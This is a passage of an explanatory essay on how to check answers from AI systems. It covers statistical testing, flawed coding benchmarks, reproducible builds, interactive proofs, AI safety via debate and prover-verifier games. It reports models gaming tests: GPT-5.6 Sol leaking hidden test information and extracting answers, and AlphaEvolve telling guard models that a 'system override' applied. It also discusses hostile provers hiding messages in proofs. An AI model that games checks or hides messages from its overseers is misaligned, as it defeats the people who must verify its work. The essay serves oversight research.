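When an answer comes without a proof, people can still test it by running a program on many inputs, compiling the same source code twice, or repeating an experiment in another laboratory. This is the weakest of the three grades of evidence, but it applies to far more answers than proof does, and most software in use has never had anything stronger.

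### What 3,000 passes rule out

Suppose a program gives a wrong output on a fraction p of its inputs. It passes a test on one random input with probability 1 − p, and passes n independent tests of this kind with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1 per cent and n is 3,000, that is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5 per cent. A program with a higher p is even less likely to pass all 3,000 tests, so 3,000 passes rule out a p above 0.1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

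For other values of n, the limit is about 3/n. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million takes about 3 million tests. At a hundredth of a second per test, 3,000 tests take half a minute and 3 million take more than eight hours.

The limit applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the tests. The program that averages two numbers, for example, goes wrong when their sum is too large to store. It passes every test that uses numbers below 1,000, but fails about half of those that use numbers drawn from the whole range of positive 32-bit integers.

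Each extra attempt gives a prover another chance to pass with a faulty program. If it submits 20 programs that each fail on 0.1 per cent of inputs, the chance that at least one passes its 3,000 tests is about 64 per cent. Running about 6,000 tests on each program brings that chance back down to 5 per cent. Testers should also draw the tests after the prover has submitted the program, because a prover that knows the tests can write a program that stores the right answers to them and gets everything else wrong.

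With those precautions, the limit holds even if the prover is hostile, but it does not cover inputs that an adversary chooses. Suppose a program checks passwords correctly except that it also lets in anyone who types one particular 64-bit number. The chance that 3,000 random tests include that number is about one in 6 × 10¹⁵. The program fails on far less than 0.1 per cent of inputs, as the tests indicate, but anyone who knows the number can get in every time. A formal proof that the program admits only valid passwords would have to cover every input, including that one.

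### Tests that misjudge repairs

A tester also needs a way to tell whether an output is right. Multiplying a number's proposed factors shows whether they are correct, but for most software, people write down some examples of correct behaviour and hope that they cover the cases that matter.

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, measures how well AI systems repair software. Its 500 problems come from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. The system receives a bug report and the faulty code, and its repair counts as correct if it passes two sets of tests that the system never sees. One set fails on the faulty code and passes once the bug is fixed, and the other checks that the rest of the software still works.

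Three experts reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release. In February 2026 OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). The most common flaw was a test that accepts only one way of fixing the bug. In one case the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. In another, the tests check for three bug fixes that the project's own programmers had made at once, but the problem describes only one of the bugs.

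Those 82 problems are 16.4 per cent of the set. If nobody could solve them fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84 per cent, and the best published score at the time was 80.9 per cent. A model could score higher by memorising answers, since the projects and their repairs are public and used in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one, the model recalled in its written reasoning that a later version of the software had a setting called `edit_only`, which the hidden tests required but the problem did not clearly ask for. For some problems, every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the wording. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test, and the research organisation Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

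OpenAI recommended a harder test, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. In eight months the best models' score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 per cent to 80.3 per cent. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents and a researcher then reviewed them, as did five engineers per task, working separately. The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks broken and the engineers judged 249 broken, so OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the test is faulty.

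Many of the faults make the tests too strict, so the tests reject some good answers. For an oracle, tests that let an incomplete repair pass are worse. The engineers named such tests as the main problem in 9.4 per cent of all the tasks, compared with 4.1 per cent in the review led by AI agents. Both figures may be too low, because the 445 tasks that passed the filter did not get the same close review.

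Experts wrote these tests, and thousands of people had used them. A company that asks an oracle for a new program will usually have tests that fewer people have examined, and more code than its engineers can review.

### Three scores for one model

A prover can also pass tests by cheating. In June 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same set-up. It defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment, or using methods the task forbids, instead of solving the task.

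In one task, the model hid code in its preliminary submissions that revealed information about the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure, METR's usual rule | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
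| Left out of the calculation | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | more than 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may underrate the model, because it might have been able to solve the task without cheating. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than five working years.

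The first two rows depend on METR finding the cheating. It takes some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, and writes that it would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. (OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the report before publication. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result.)

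### Loopholes in scoring programs

Scoring programs in mathematics also have loopholes, and a prover can exploit them even when its only aim is a high score. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve, which found the matrix scheme with 48 multiplications, on 67 problems. They report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited weaknesses in the scoring instead of solving the problem.

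One weakness came from checking a condition at only some of the infinitely many points where it had to hold. Suppose a problem asks for a function that is never negative between 0 and 1, and the scoring program tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function (x − 0.1)(x − 0.2) passes, because it is zero at 0.1 and 0.2 and positive at the other nine points, but at 0.15 it equals −0.0025. A search that tries thousands of functions and keeps those with the best scores will tend to find functions like this, since breaking the condition between the test points often improves the score. Requiring a sum of squares, like the one that accompanied the Lyapunov function, would have ruled out such functions.

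Rounding was another weakness. One problem asks whether seven infinitely long cylinders of equal radius can all touch one another. When cylinders are nearly parallel, errors in a computer's arithmetic can make a wrong answer look correct, so Georgiev and colleagues required all the contacts to happen inside a cube of side length 100. For a problem about points and lines, they allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts, so that the program could tell exactly whether a point lay on a line. This restriction excludes some arrangements that might have been better.

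Strict scoring can also understate an answer. In a problem about the largest object that can pass through a corridor with two turns, AlphaEvolve found a shape with an estimated volume of 1.84. The scoring program counted only the small cells that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout, which guarantees a volume of at least 1.81. That is still larger than the best earlier candidate, which had a volume of about 1.77.

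In one puzzle, a player may ask three guards two yes-or-no questions to find which of three doors hides $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third tells the truth only about one particular door. Cheap language models played the guards. Within minutes AlphaEvolve found a program whose questions always locate the $110 if the guards follow their rules, but it earned only $83 on average because the models misunderstood complicated questions. AlphaEvolve tried simpler wording, then turned to tricking the models. Its final version told a guard that a system override had suspended its personality and that it must now answer truthfully. This earned $110 every time, so the scoring program gave a trick that doesn't solve the puzzle a higher score than the correct solution.

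People can limit the damage by using a fast, rough score to guide the search and an exact check to decide which answers leave the system. This works for a matrix multiplication scheme, because its 4,096 equations must hold exactly. A software repair has no exact check unless someone writes a full specification.

### Builds that anyone can repeat

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into a binary, the instructions that a computer runs. Most users download the binary, and few could tell whether it came from the published source. An attacker who broke into the machine that compiled it could add a back door that isn't in the source.

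A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source code, tools and instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical binary. Independent parties can then compile the source themselves and compare their results with the published file. If even one bit differs, something is wrong or at least unexplained. According to Levsen's *reproduce.debian.net* (2026), the cause is usually harmless. Many programs store the time they were compiled, and others store the name of the folder they were compiled in. Developers have to remove these details one by one, because a tampered binary is hard to spot among thousands that differ for harmless reasons.

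Debian, a large free operating system based on Linux, has worked on this for more than ten years. A service run by Holger Levsen rebuilds Debian's packages, using Debian's records of the original builds, and compares the results. In May 2026 it reproduced 97.2 per cent of the packages compiled for ordinary PC processors in Debian's next release, called forky, and 98.3 per cent of those that run on any processor. For trixie, the release then in use, the shares were 95.6 and 91.7 per cent. That month the release team began to keep out of forky any new package that others can't reproduce and any existing package that stops being reproducible. Gevers (2026), who announced the rule for the team, wrote that the team would grant exceptions but hoped to grant fewer over time. The practice is less common elsewhere. Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that promotes it, reports that two in three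 apps in IzzyOnDroid, a collection of Android apps, had become reproducible.

A rebuild takes about as much computing as the first build and almost no human time, so it is one of the easiest checks to run. It is also much stronger than a thousand passed tests, since it covers every instruction in the file. But it shows only that the binary matches the source. Levsen points out that insecure software is still insecure when it builds reproducibly. If a hostile prover put a back door in the source, every rebuilt copy will contain it.

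People also have to rely on whoever does the rebuilding. Levsen asks his audience whether they want to put all their trust in him, and urges others to run the service too. He knew of five or six installations for Debian.

### A compiler that hides its changes

In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described an attack that people could not detect by reading a program's source code or rebuilding the program.

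1. Someone changes a compiler so that, whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords at login, it adds a secret password.
2. They also make it recognise its own source code, and add both changes whenever it compiles a new version of itself.
3. They compile this altered source once, and then restore the original source.

The source code of both the login program and the compiler is now clean, but every compiler that descends from the altered binary carries the attack. Reproducible builds don't help, because everyone who uses that compiler gets the same infected binary.

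In 2005 David A. Wheeler published a way to detect the attack, which he developed further in his 2009 doctoral thesis. The method tests a suspect compiler, P, whose makers say they produced it by having the compiler compile its own source. The tester needs that source and a second compiler, T, from somewhere else.

1. Compile the source of P with T. The result, X, does the same job as an honest P, though its instructions differ because T has its own way of writing them.
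2. Compile the source of P again, this time with X. Call the result Y.
3. Compare Y with P, bit by bit.

David A. Wheeler's method checks a compiler, P, for Thompson's attack, in which a compiler secretly inserts malicious code into new copies of itself. A second compiler, T, compiles P's source code to produce X, and X compiles the same source code to produce Y. If P doesn't contain the attack, P and Y should be identical, because both were made by compiling that source code with a compiler that follows it. If it does, X and Y still don't, so P and Y differ. The method only works if builds are reproducible, meaning that the compiler always gives the same output for the same input. T may be slow or full of unrelated faults, and could even contain a different attack, as long as it compiles this source code correctly. Wheeler applied the method to the GNU C compiler, one of the most widely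 used, with Intel's compiler as T.

If T contained the same hidden changes as P, the comparison would succeed and the attack would remain. This is unlikely for two compilers with separate histories, but would be more likely if one AI system had written both. It matters for proofs too, because the compiler that built a proof checker is part of the checker's trusted base.

### Two claims about new materials

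Laboratory experiments are harder to repeat than software builds, and a repeated experiment can give the same wrong result as the original. Two announcements from November 2023 illustrate this.

Google DeepMind reported that GNoME, a neural network, had found 2.2 million new crystal structures, of which about 381,000 were stable, meaning they should not break down into other materials. The evidence came from calculations based on quantum mechanics. Laboratories elsewhere had by then independently made 736 of the structures, about one in 500 of the stable ones. In 2024 the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many entries, for example, contained rare radioactive elements, so few people would want to make them.

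The other announcement came from the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, which reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. The robots mixed and heated powders, and software identified the products from X-ray patterns. Within two months, Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues had reviewed the products and concluded that none was new. They thought two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds whose atoms are less orderly than the A-Lab had predicted. A predicted crystal with two metals in alternating positions can have an X-ray pattern much like that of a real crystal with the same metals mixed at random over those positions. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, accepted that a person could have analysed the patterns better, but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do.

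Another laboratory that followed the A-Lab's recipes would probably have made the same powders and measured the same patterns. The mistake was in interpreting the patterns, and crystallographers found it after a few weeks of reading.

### What repeating an experiment buys

Repeating an experiment works well against errors caused by chance. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 hypotheses, 10 of them true. A laboratory tests each one with an experiment that detects 80 per cent of true effects and wrongly reports an effect for 5 per cent of the false hypotheses.

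| Round | True hypotheses that pass | False hypotheses that pass | Share of passes that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 8 | 49.5 | 14 per cent |
| Repeat of the passes | 6.4 | 2.5 | 72 per cent |
| Second repeat | 5.1 | 0.1 | 98 per cent |

Most of the first results are false. Requiring each result to pass two repeats removes nearly all of the false ones, but also about half of the true ones. The calculation assumes that errors are independent between rounds, but a false result caused by a contaminated chemical or a faulty measure may pass every time. A hostile prover that also designs the experiment could choose one with such a fault.

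A check by an outside laboratory is the least likely to share the errors of the answer it tests. In 2025 Google tested its AI co-scientist, a group of language-model agents that propose and rank hypotheses, on a question that José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had studied for about ten years: how certain pieces of DNA spread between distant species of bacteria. In two days the system's leading hypothesis was that the DNA uses tails from different viruses, which the team had already found in unpublished experiments. The experiments came first, so nobody could have adjusted them to suit the answer. The match is less impressive because the system had read an earlier paper by the same team that contained part of the idea.

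Gary Peltz's laboratory at Stanford also used lab-grown human tissue to test the co-scientist's suggestions for treating liver scarring. Drugs aimed at two of the three suggested targets reduced the scarring. This was a first test by outsiders, not a replication of an earlier one. The result may not carry over to patients, and finding out would take years.

Edison Scientific's Kosmos, announced in November 2025, analyses data and reads papers for up to 12 hours and then writes a report. Independent scientists checked 102 statements from its reports and judged 79.4 per cent accurate. The share was above 85 per cent for statements about data analysis but below 60 per cent for those that combined several findings into an interpretation. An expert has to judge an interpretation, as with the A-Lab's X-ray patterns, because it cannot be rerun like an analysis. Three of the seven discoveries that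 Edison highlighted matched findings that other researchers had made and that Kosmos had not read during its runs.

### AI systems that repeat published work

AI systems can take over some of the repetition. CORE-Bench, from researchers at Princeton, tests whether they can rerun the code and data from 90 published papers and report the results. When it appeared in 2024, the best system solved 21 per cent of the hardest tasks. In December 2025 its makers declared it solved. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78 per cent with a better set-up, and 95 per cent after they corrected the grading, which here too had been rejecting right answers.

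PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, is harder because systems may not use the original code. They must read a machine-learning paper, write their own programs and run the experiments. OpenAI and the papers' authors listed 8,316 items to grade across 20 papers. The best system then available earned 21 per cent of the credit. On three of the papers, people with doctoral training in machine learning reached 41 per cent after 48 hours of work.

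Rerunning someone's code takes little effort, but it repeats their mistakes. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that countries with public debt above 90 per cent of national income had average growth of −0.1 per cent a year. Recalculating their spreadsheet would have given −0.1 again. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, tried to rebuild the result from public data and couldn't. When he obtained the spreadsheet, he and two colleagues found that a formula left out five countries, and that Reinhart and Rogoff had excluded some data and weighted the rest unusually. Herndon and his colleagues published a corrected figure of 2.2 per cent in 2013.

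Herndon could do this because the data came from public sources. If a prover supplies both the data and the analysis, even a carefully rebuilt analysis will agree with the original, and only new measurements can expose a fault in the data.

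## Interactive proofs and trained verifiers

A verifier can learn more from a prover by asking questions that the prover can't predict. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff defined the interactive proof, a conversation in which a weak verifier with a supply of random numbers questions a prover with unlimited computing power. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true statement with high probability, and no prover may convince it of a false one with more than a small probability. Unlike some of Blum and Kannan's randomised checkers, an interactive proof must work even against a prover that remembers every question and adapts its false answers to them.

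### Telling two graphs apart

A graph is a set of points, some joined by lines. Two graphs are the same if relabelling the points of one produces the other, and the relabelling certifies this. Trying every relabelling can show that two graphs differ, but it takes 720 attempts for six points and about 10¹⁵⁸ for a hundred. No known type of certificate for showing that two graphs differ is always short.

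Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson found an interactive proof instead. Suppose one graph is a hexagon and the other is two separate triangles, so both have six points and six lines.

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the graphs.
2. It shuffles the labels of that graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover names the graph it came from.
4. The verifier compares this reply with the coin.

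If the graphs differ, a powerful enough prover always answers correctly. In this example, it can follow the lines from any point and see whether it returns after three steps or six. If the graphs are the same, a shuffled copy is equally likely to have come from either, so the prover can only guess. A cheating prover therefore passes k rounds with probability 2⁻ᵏ, which for 20 rounds is less than one in a million.

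The verifier made each question itself, so it knows the answer without having to solve the original problem. The coin tosses must stay secret, since a prover that could see them would pass every round. Unlike a formal proof, which a second checker can verify, the record of the conversation is not evidence for anyone else, because anyone can write a perfect one by inventing the coin tosses.

This gain requires randomness. If the prover could predict every question, it could write out the whole conversation in advance as a certificate, and interaction would add nothing to NP.

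### IP = PSPACE

IP is the class of questions that have an interactive proof with a polynomial-time verifier. PSPACE is the class of questions that a program can decide using an amount of memory polynomial in the input's length, with no limit on running time. *State of the Art Report* (2023) credits Adi Shamir with the proof, published in 1992, that the two classes are equal. PSPACE contains both NP and coNP, so every unsatisfiable formula has a short interactive proof that it is unsatisfiable, even if it has no short certificate.

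The method turns logic into arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "P and not Q" becomes p(1 − q). Summing this expression over all 0 and 1 values of p and q gives the number of assignments that make the formula true, which here is 1. Suppose a cheating prover claims that the total is 0, which would mean the formula is unsatisfiable.

1. The verifier asks for the sum over q as a straight-line formula in p. The true formula is p, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 1. The cheat needs values that add up to 0, so it sends something else, such as 2p − 1.
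2. The verifier picks a value of p at random from a million numbers, say 5. The cheat's formula gives 9 and the true one gives 5. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a random value almost always exposes a difference.
3. The cheat must now defend the claim that 5(1 − q) adds up to 9 over q = 0 and q = 1. It sends a straight-line formula in q. The verifier picks a random q, say 7, works out for itself that 5(1 − 7) is −30, and compares.

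The cheat goes undetected with a probability of at most two in a million. A formula with 100 variables needs 100 such rounds, while trying every choice would take about 10³⁰ steps. Longer formulas give curves that can cross more often, so the verifier draws from a larger range. It does the arithmetic modulo a large prime to keep the numbers short. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) gives a machine-checked proof in Isabelle that a general version of this method is secure.

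The honest prover has to do the 10³⁰ steps, because Shamir's theorem limits only the verifier's work. Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum later designed "doubly-efficient" proofs, in which the prover also runs in polynomial time. These proofs suit computations that split into many parallel parts.

The question must also be formal. In the last step, the verifier evaluates the formula at p = 5 and q = 7, which is possible only because the formula has been converted to arithmetic. A person's judgement about whether a contract clause is fair can't be evaluated at numbers like these. Two papers from 1994 proved that IP = PSPACE can fail when a computation may consult a black box, which answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. In AI safety, human judgement is usually the black box.

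### Two provers who argue

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) avoided this difficulty in *AI safety via debate* by adding a second prover. In their zero-sum game, two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information.

One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She has to split her count, and says there are 16 below 50 and 10 above. Bob knows there are only 15 below 50, so he disputes that half, and she has to split it again. After at most seven splits they reach a single number, such as 33, which Alice has counted as prime. The judge only has to check a few additions and test whether that number is prime.

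Irving and colleagues proved that debate before a polynomial-time judge can settle any question in PSPACE if both sides play optimally. The judge's last step can be a human opinion, because the method does no arithmetic on it. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge decides the last step correctly. Using debate to train AI systems also depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say needs testing in each setting. In their small test, debaters chose which pixels of a handwritten digit to reveal to a program. With six pixels, debate raised accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent.

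No AI system has unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024, first released in 2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed debates that an honest debater can win with little more work than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, one debater writes out every step of its reasoning, the other points to one step, and the verifier checks only that step. For example, if reviewing a contract takes 10,000 judgements, a human verifier makes only one of them.

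People disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat each human judgement as random and require that the conclusion not depend too sensitively on these judgements. If the probability of every human answer shifts by at most δ, the probability of the conclusion must shift by less than K × δ, for some constant K. An average of 1,000 yes-or-no answers meets this condition with a small K, but a test of whether the number of yeses is odd does not, because changing one answer reverses the result.

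The number of human judgements then grows with K² and doesn't depend on the length of the argument. Even at K = 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million judgements when B objects. Brown-Cohen and colleagues did not try to make this practical, and their Lean proof of the theorem uses different constants.

Their results also assume that a person could verify the argument by reading all of it, and that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately. People judge debates only during training. Afterwards they trust A's answer unless B objects. The theorems assume that B gains by exposing A, so they don't cover two systems that both aim to get a false answer accepted.

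### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

When the full argument is too long to write out, debaters have to break it into parts, and a dishonest one can exploit this. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020 with an example about primes. Alice claims that a number is prime. She splits the possible divisors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. If the number is 8051, Bob picks the range that contains its divisor 83 and wins. If it is the product of two secret 1000-digit primes, Bob can use a quick test to learn that the number is composite, but he can't find a range that contains a divisor, so he knows that one of Alice's claims is false but not which one.

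In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Bob instead gives probabilities for Alice's claims, and Alice must pick a claim and say whether his probability is too high or too low. Bob doesn't know which of the 100 ranges contains the divisor, so he says that exactly one claim is false and that each is equally likely to be false, which gives each claim a 99 per cent chance of being true. This is consistent with his view that the number is composite. Alice doesn't know where the divisor is either, and her reward depends on the size of Bob's error, which is probably only one percentage point whichever range she picks.

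In both parts of the theorem, d is the number of times the debaters split the problem, and ρ measures how fragile the argument is.

- **Completeness:** If Alice can answer every claim she makes, and her argument has fragility at most ρ, honest play earns her at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness:** For any strategy of Alice's, some Bob with moderately more computing power holds her average reward to her share of correct answers times the same quantity, plus a small error.

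An argument has fragility ρ if errors that affect each claim with probability at most ε change the conclusion with probability at most ρε. Suppose two thirds of all studies find that a drug works. Overturning the majority requires discrediting a quarter of those favourable studies, so ρ is 4. In an argument with q steps that all have to be right, one error is enough to change the conclusion, so ρ is q, the worst possible value. Mathematical proofs, the reasoning that formal checkers handle best, are arguments of this kind, so this type of debate helps least with them.

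Bob's work also grows in proportion to 2³ᵠ, where q is now the number of claims in each split. This factor is 64 for two claims and more than a billion for ten.

Soundness holds only on average over the questions people ask. A system that answers 999 questions honestly and lies on the thousandth loses about a thousandth of its reward. That loss may be too small to deter a system with other goals that the lie would serve.

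An earlier version of the paper had an error in the main theorem, in the definition of stability. Three of the current authors found and fixed it, and the corrected version is dated July 2026.

A correct theorem about debate would be only part of a case for trusting a system. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl (2025) considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The case for trusting the agent needs four claims: that it has become good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, that it stays honest once in use, and that its work can tolerate some errors. Theorems about debate mainly help support the second claim.

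### Spot checks with one prover

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally capable systems, one of them truthful. They return to a single prover and ask when it can prove a result that depends on human judgements. Earlier work had shown that no method covers every case. If the result depends on each of many unpredictable judgements, the verifier has to check them all.

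Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the result would stay the same if a small share of the judgements changed. One of their protocols works like this:

1. The prover commits to a full list of questions and human answers, using a cryptographic fingerprint that prevents later changes.
2. It proves that the result follows from the list. This part is formal, so known methods apply.
3. The verifier picks entries at random, and people answer those questions themselves.

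Suppose the list has 10,000 answers and the result still holds if up to 100 are wrong. A cheating prover must falsify more than 100 entries to change the result, and 500 random checks would miss all of them less than 1 per cent of the time. People then answer 500 questions instead of 10,000. This version is sound only against provers that can't break the cryptography. Versions that are sound against any prover require more work from the verifier.

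Both this paper and the one on doubly-efficient debate use long legal contracts as an example, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions of dollars. The claim that a contract has no faulty clause is extremely fragile, because a single faulty clause makes it false. Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against careless reviewers, but not against a cheat that chooses where to lie. With five people for each of 10,000 clauses, the cheat needs to falsify only three of the 50,000 answers, and random checks would almost certainly miss them.

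### Training models to prove their answers

Noga Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained what they call self-proving models to convince a hand-coded verifier that their answers were correct. They tested the approach on finding greatest common divisors. A small transformer had to give the divisor along with numbers that prove it, like the 14 and 15 in 14 × 8633 − 15 × 8051 = 97. It learned by imitating exchanges that the verifier had accepted, and by reinforcement learning with the verifier's verdicts as rewards.

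Training affects only how often the model produces an acceptable proof. The verifier stays fixed, so it remains sound for every input however badly training goes. Training the model against a fixed verifier is the safest way to combine trained models with interactive proofs, but it works only for questions that have a formal verifier.

Cem Anil and colleagues (2021) trained both the prover and the verifier. In their prover-verifier game, one network tries to convince another that the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes", and the second learns when to accept the claim. They tested this on toy problems and found that the result depends on the rules of the game, such as which player commits to its strategy first.

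Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, moved the game to school mathematics, with models from the GPT-4 family. They first trained a model only to get the right answers. Its solutions became so strange that people who had 45 seconds to judge each one did noticeably worse than before the training. They then trained a prover together with a much smaller verifier, in repeated rounds:

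1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover receives one of two roles at random. In the "helpful" role it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect ones that do.
3. The next verifier trains on solutions from the new prover as well as the old ones.

Over the rounds, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately and more quickly, although only the small model, and no people, had taken part in the training. People also became worse at spotting the errors in the sneaky solutions, but Kirchner and colleagues warn that the study behind this result may have been flawed. They call the loss of accuracy that came with readable solutions a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the helpful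 prover solved about 60 per cent of the problems, while the model trained only for correct answers solved 80 per cent.

Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power. When the two had equal power, the verifier did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues also trained new provers to attack the finished verifiers. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power could still be fooled until the fourth round. One with a hundredth resisted every attack after the initial round, but each attack lasted only 8,000 training steps.

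Kim and Lee avoid the legibility tax by splitting the prover in two. They train a solver only to get the right answer, and a translator to rewrite its solution so that a small verifier can check it. The translator must keep the solver's answer, and it loses reward for making the solution convincing when that answer is wrong. On 1,024 test problems, the solver and translator together got 56.9 per cent right, almost the same as the solver's 57.0 alone, while Kim and Lee's version of the older game got 22.3. The models were small, and Kim and Lee did not test whether people find the translations easier to check.

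### Stronger models make errors that are harder to catch

Kirchner and colleagues trained provers against their verifiers, but most people who use one model to check another just ask a general model whether a solution is correct. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured how well this works with 15 models, each of which solved problems and judged the others' solutions. The 4,444 problems all had known answers and covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language.

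Most verifiers recognised correct solutions well, but they rejected a smaller share of wrong solutions when stronger models had written them. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 per cent of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17 per cent of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Wrong solutions from weak models often contain contradictions, while strong models tend to make a mistake early, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it.

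Suppose a model is right 80 per cent of the time and the verifier accepts 95 per cent of its correct solutions. If the verifier rejects 68 per cent of the wrong ones, about 92 per cent of the accepted solutions are right. If it rejects only 17 per cent, the share is 82 per cent, barely above the 80 per cent without a verifier.

A stronger verifier helped on problems of medium difficulty, but on the hardest ones GPT-4o was hardly more useful than a model with 7 billion parameters. All these models are now old. Newer verifiers surely catch more of the same errors, but newer provers also make subtler ones, and the study suggests that the gap between prover and verifier is what matters. The errors in the study were also unintentional, whereas a hostile prover would choose the wrong solutions most likely to pass.

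### A verifier that can be persuaded

In the graph protocol, each round halves a cheating prover's chance of going undetected because the verifier tosses a new coin. Asking a trained verifier about the same solution 20 times does not make the verdict more reliable in the same way, because a plausible argument that misleads the verifier once will probably mislead it again.

Theorists have looked for guarantees that still hold when the verifier is trained. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives conditions under which a verifier can learn to reject all false reasoning on most problems, though it also rejects some correct reasoning. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) extends such guarantees to provers that adapt their attempts to the verifier's earlier verdicts. In both papers, the verifier learns from examples whose correctness is already known. The guarantee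 in *On Learning Verifiers* also assumes that new problems resemble those examples, but people would want an oracle mainly for problems that don't.

Human verifiers also have weaknesses. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory treats the verifier as an algorithm that carries out every check exactly, while a person questioning a language model makes mistakes. In the experiments for *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), language models write debate speeches from a fixed plan of facts, citations and conclusions, and a separate style plan may change only how the speech connects them. The paper concludes that cognitive biases compromise debate as a safety method. A proof checker does not have this weakness, because the style of a proof has no effect on whether each step follows.

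Rechecking old answers with a retrained verifier is also less useful than rechecking them with a repaired proof checker. If the retrained verifier gives a different verdict on an old answer, people still have to find out which verdict was wrong.

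## Limiting the prover's choice among valid answers

A proof checker tests only whether a proof is valid, but people who read the proof afterwards see everything the prover put into it. Most theorems have many valid proofs, so a prover that can't get a false statement accepted can still choose which valid proof people read. One commenter on Christiano's 2010 post *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* called this choice the "degrees of freedom besides correctness".

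Suppose people ask for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8051. The prover can answer 83 and 97, or 97 and 83, so it has one bit of free choice. For 8052 there are 22 possible answers, which gives the prover between four and five bits. A longer proof with 100 places where two steps could come in either order has 2¹⁰⁰ equally valid versions. By picking one, the prover makes 100 bits of free choice, enough to send a 21-letter message to anyone who knows the code. Real proofs give the prover far more choice, because it can also name its lemmas and add unnecessary steps.

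A question with only one right answer leaves the prover no choice. For example, the prime factors of 8052 in increasing order can only be 2, 2, 3, 11, 61. Christiano pointed out in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* that when a problem has several solutions, the AI can influence people by choosing among them. Most practical questions have several solutions, because many routes, designs and proofs are good enough for the people who ask for them.

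### Christiano's filter

In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano tried to get a full proof out of a hostile prover without letting it choose the proof. He imagined a genie in a bottle that wants to destroy civilisation but cares even more about being released than about that. An AI system in the same position might want a reward button pressed before a punishment button. Each question goes through these steps:

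1. People program the filter to recognise a solution.
2. A newly started prover has ten minutes to send a solution to the filter.
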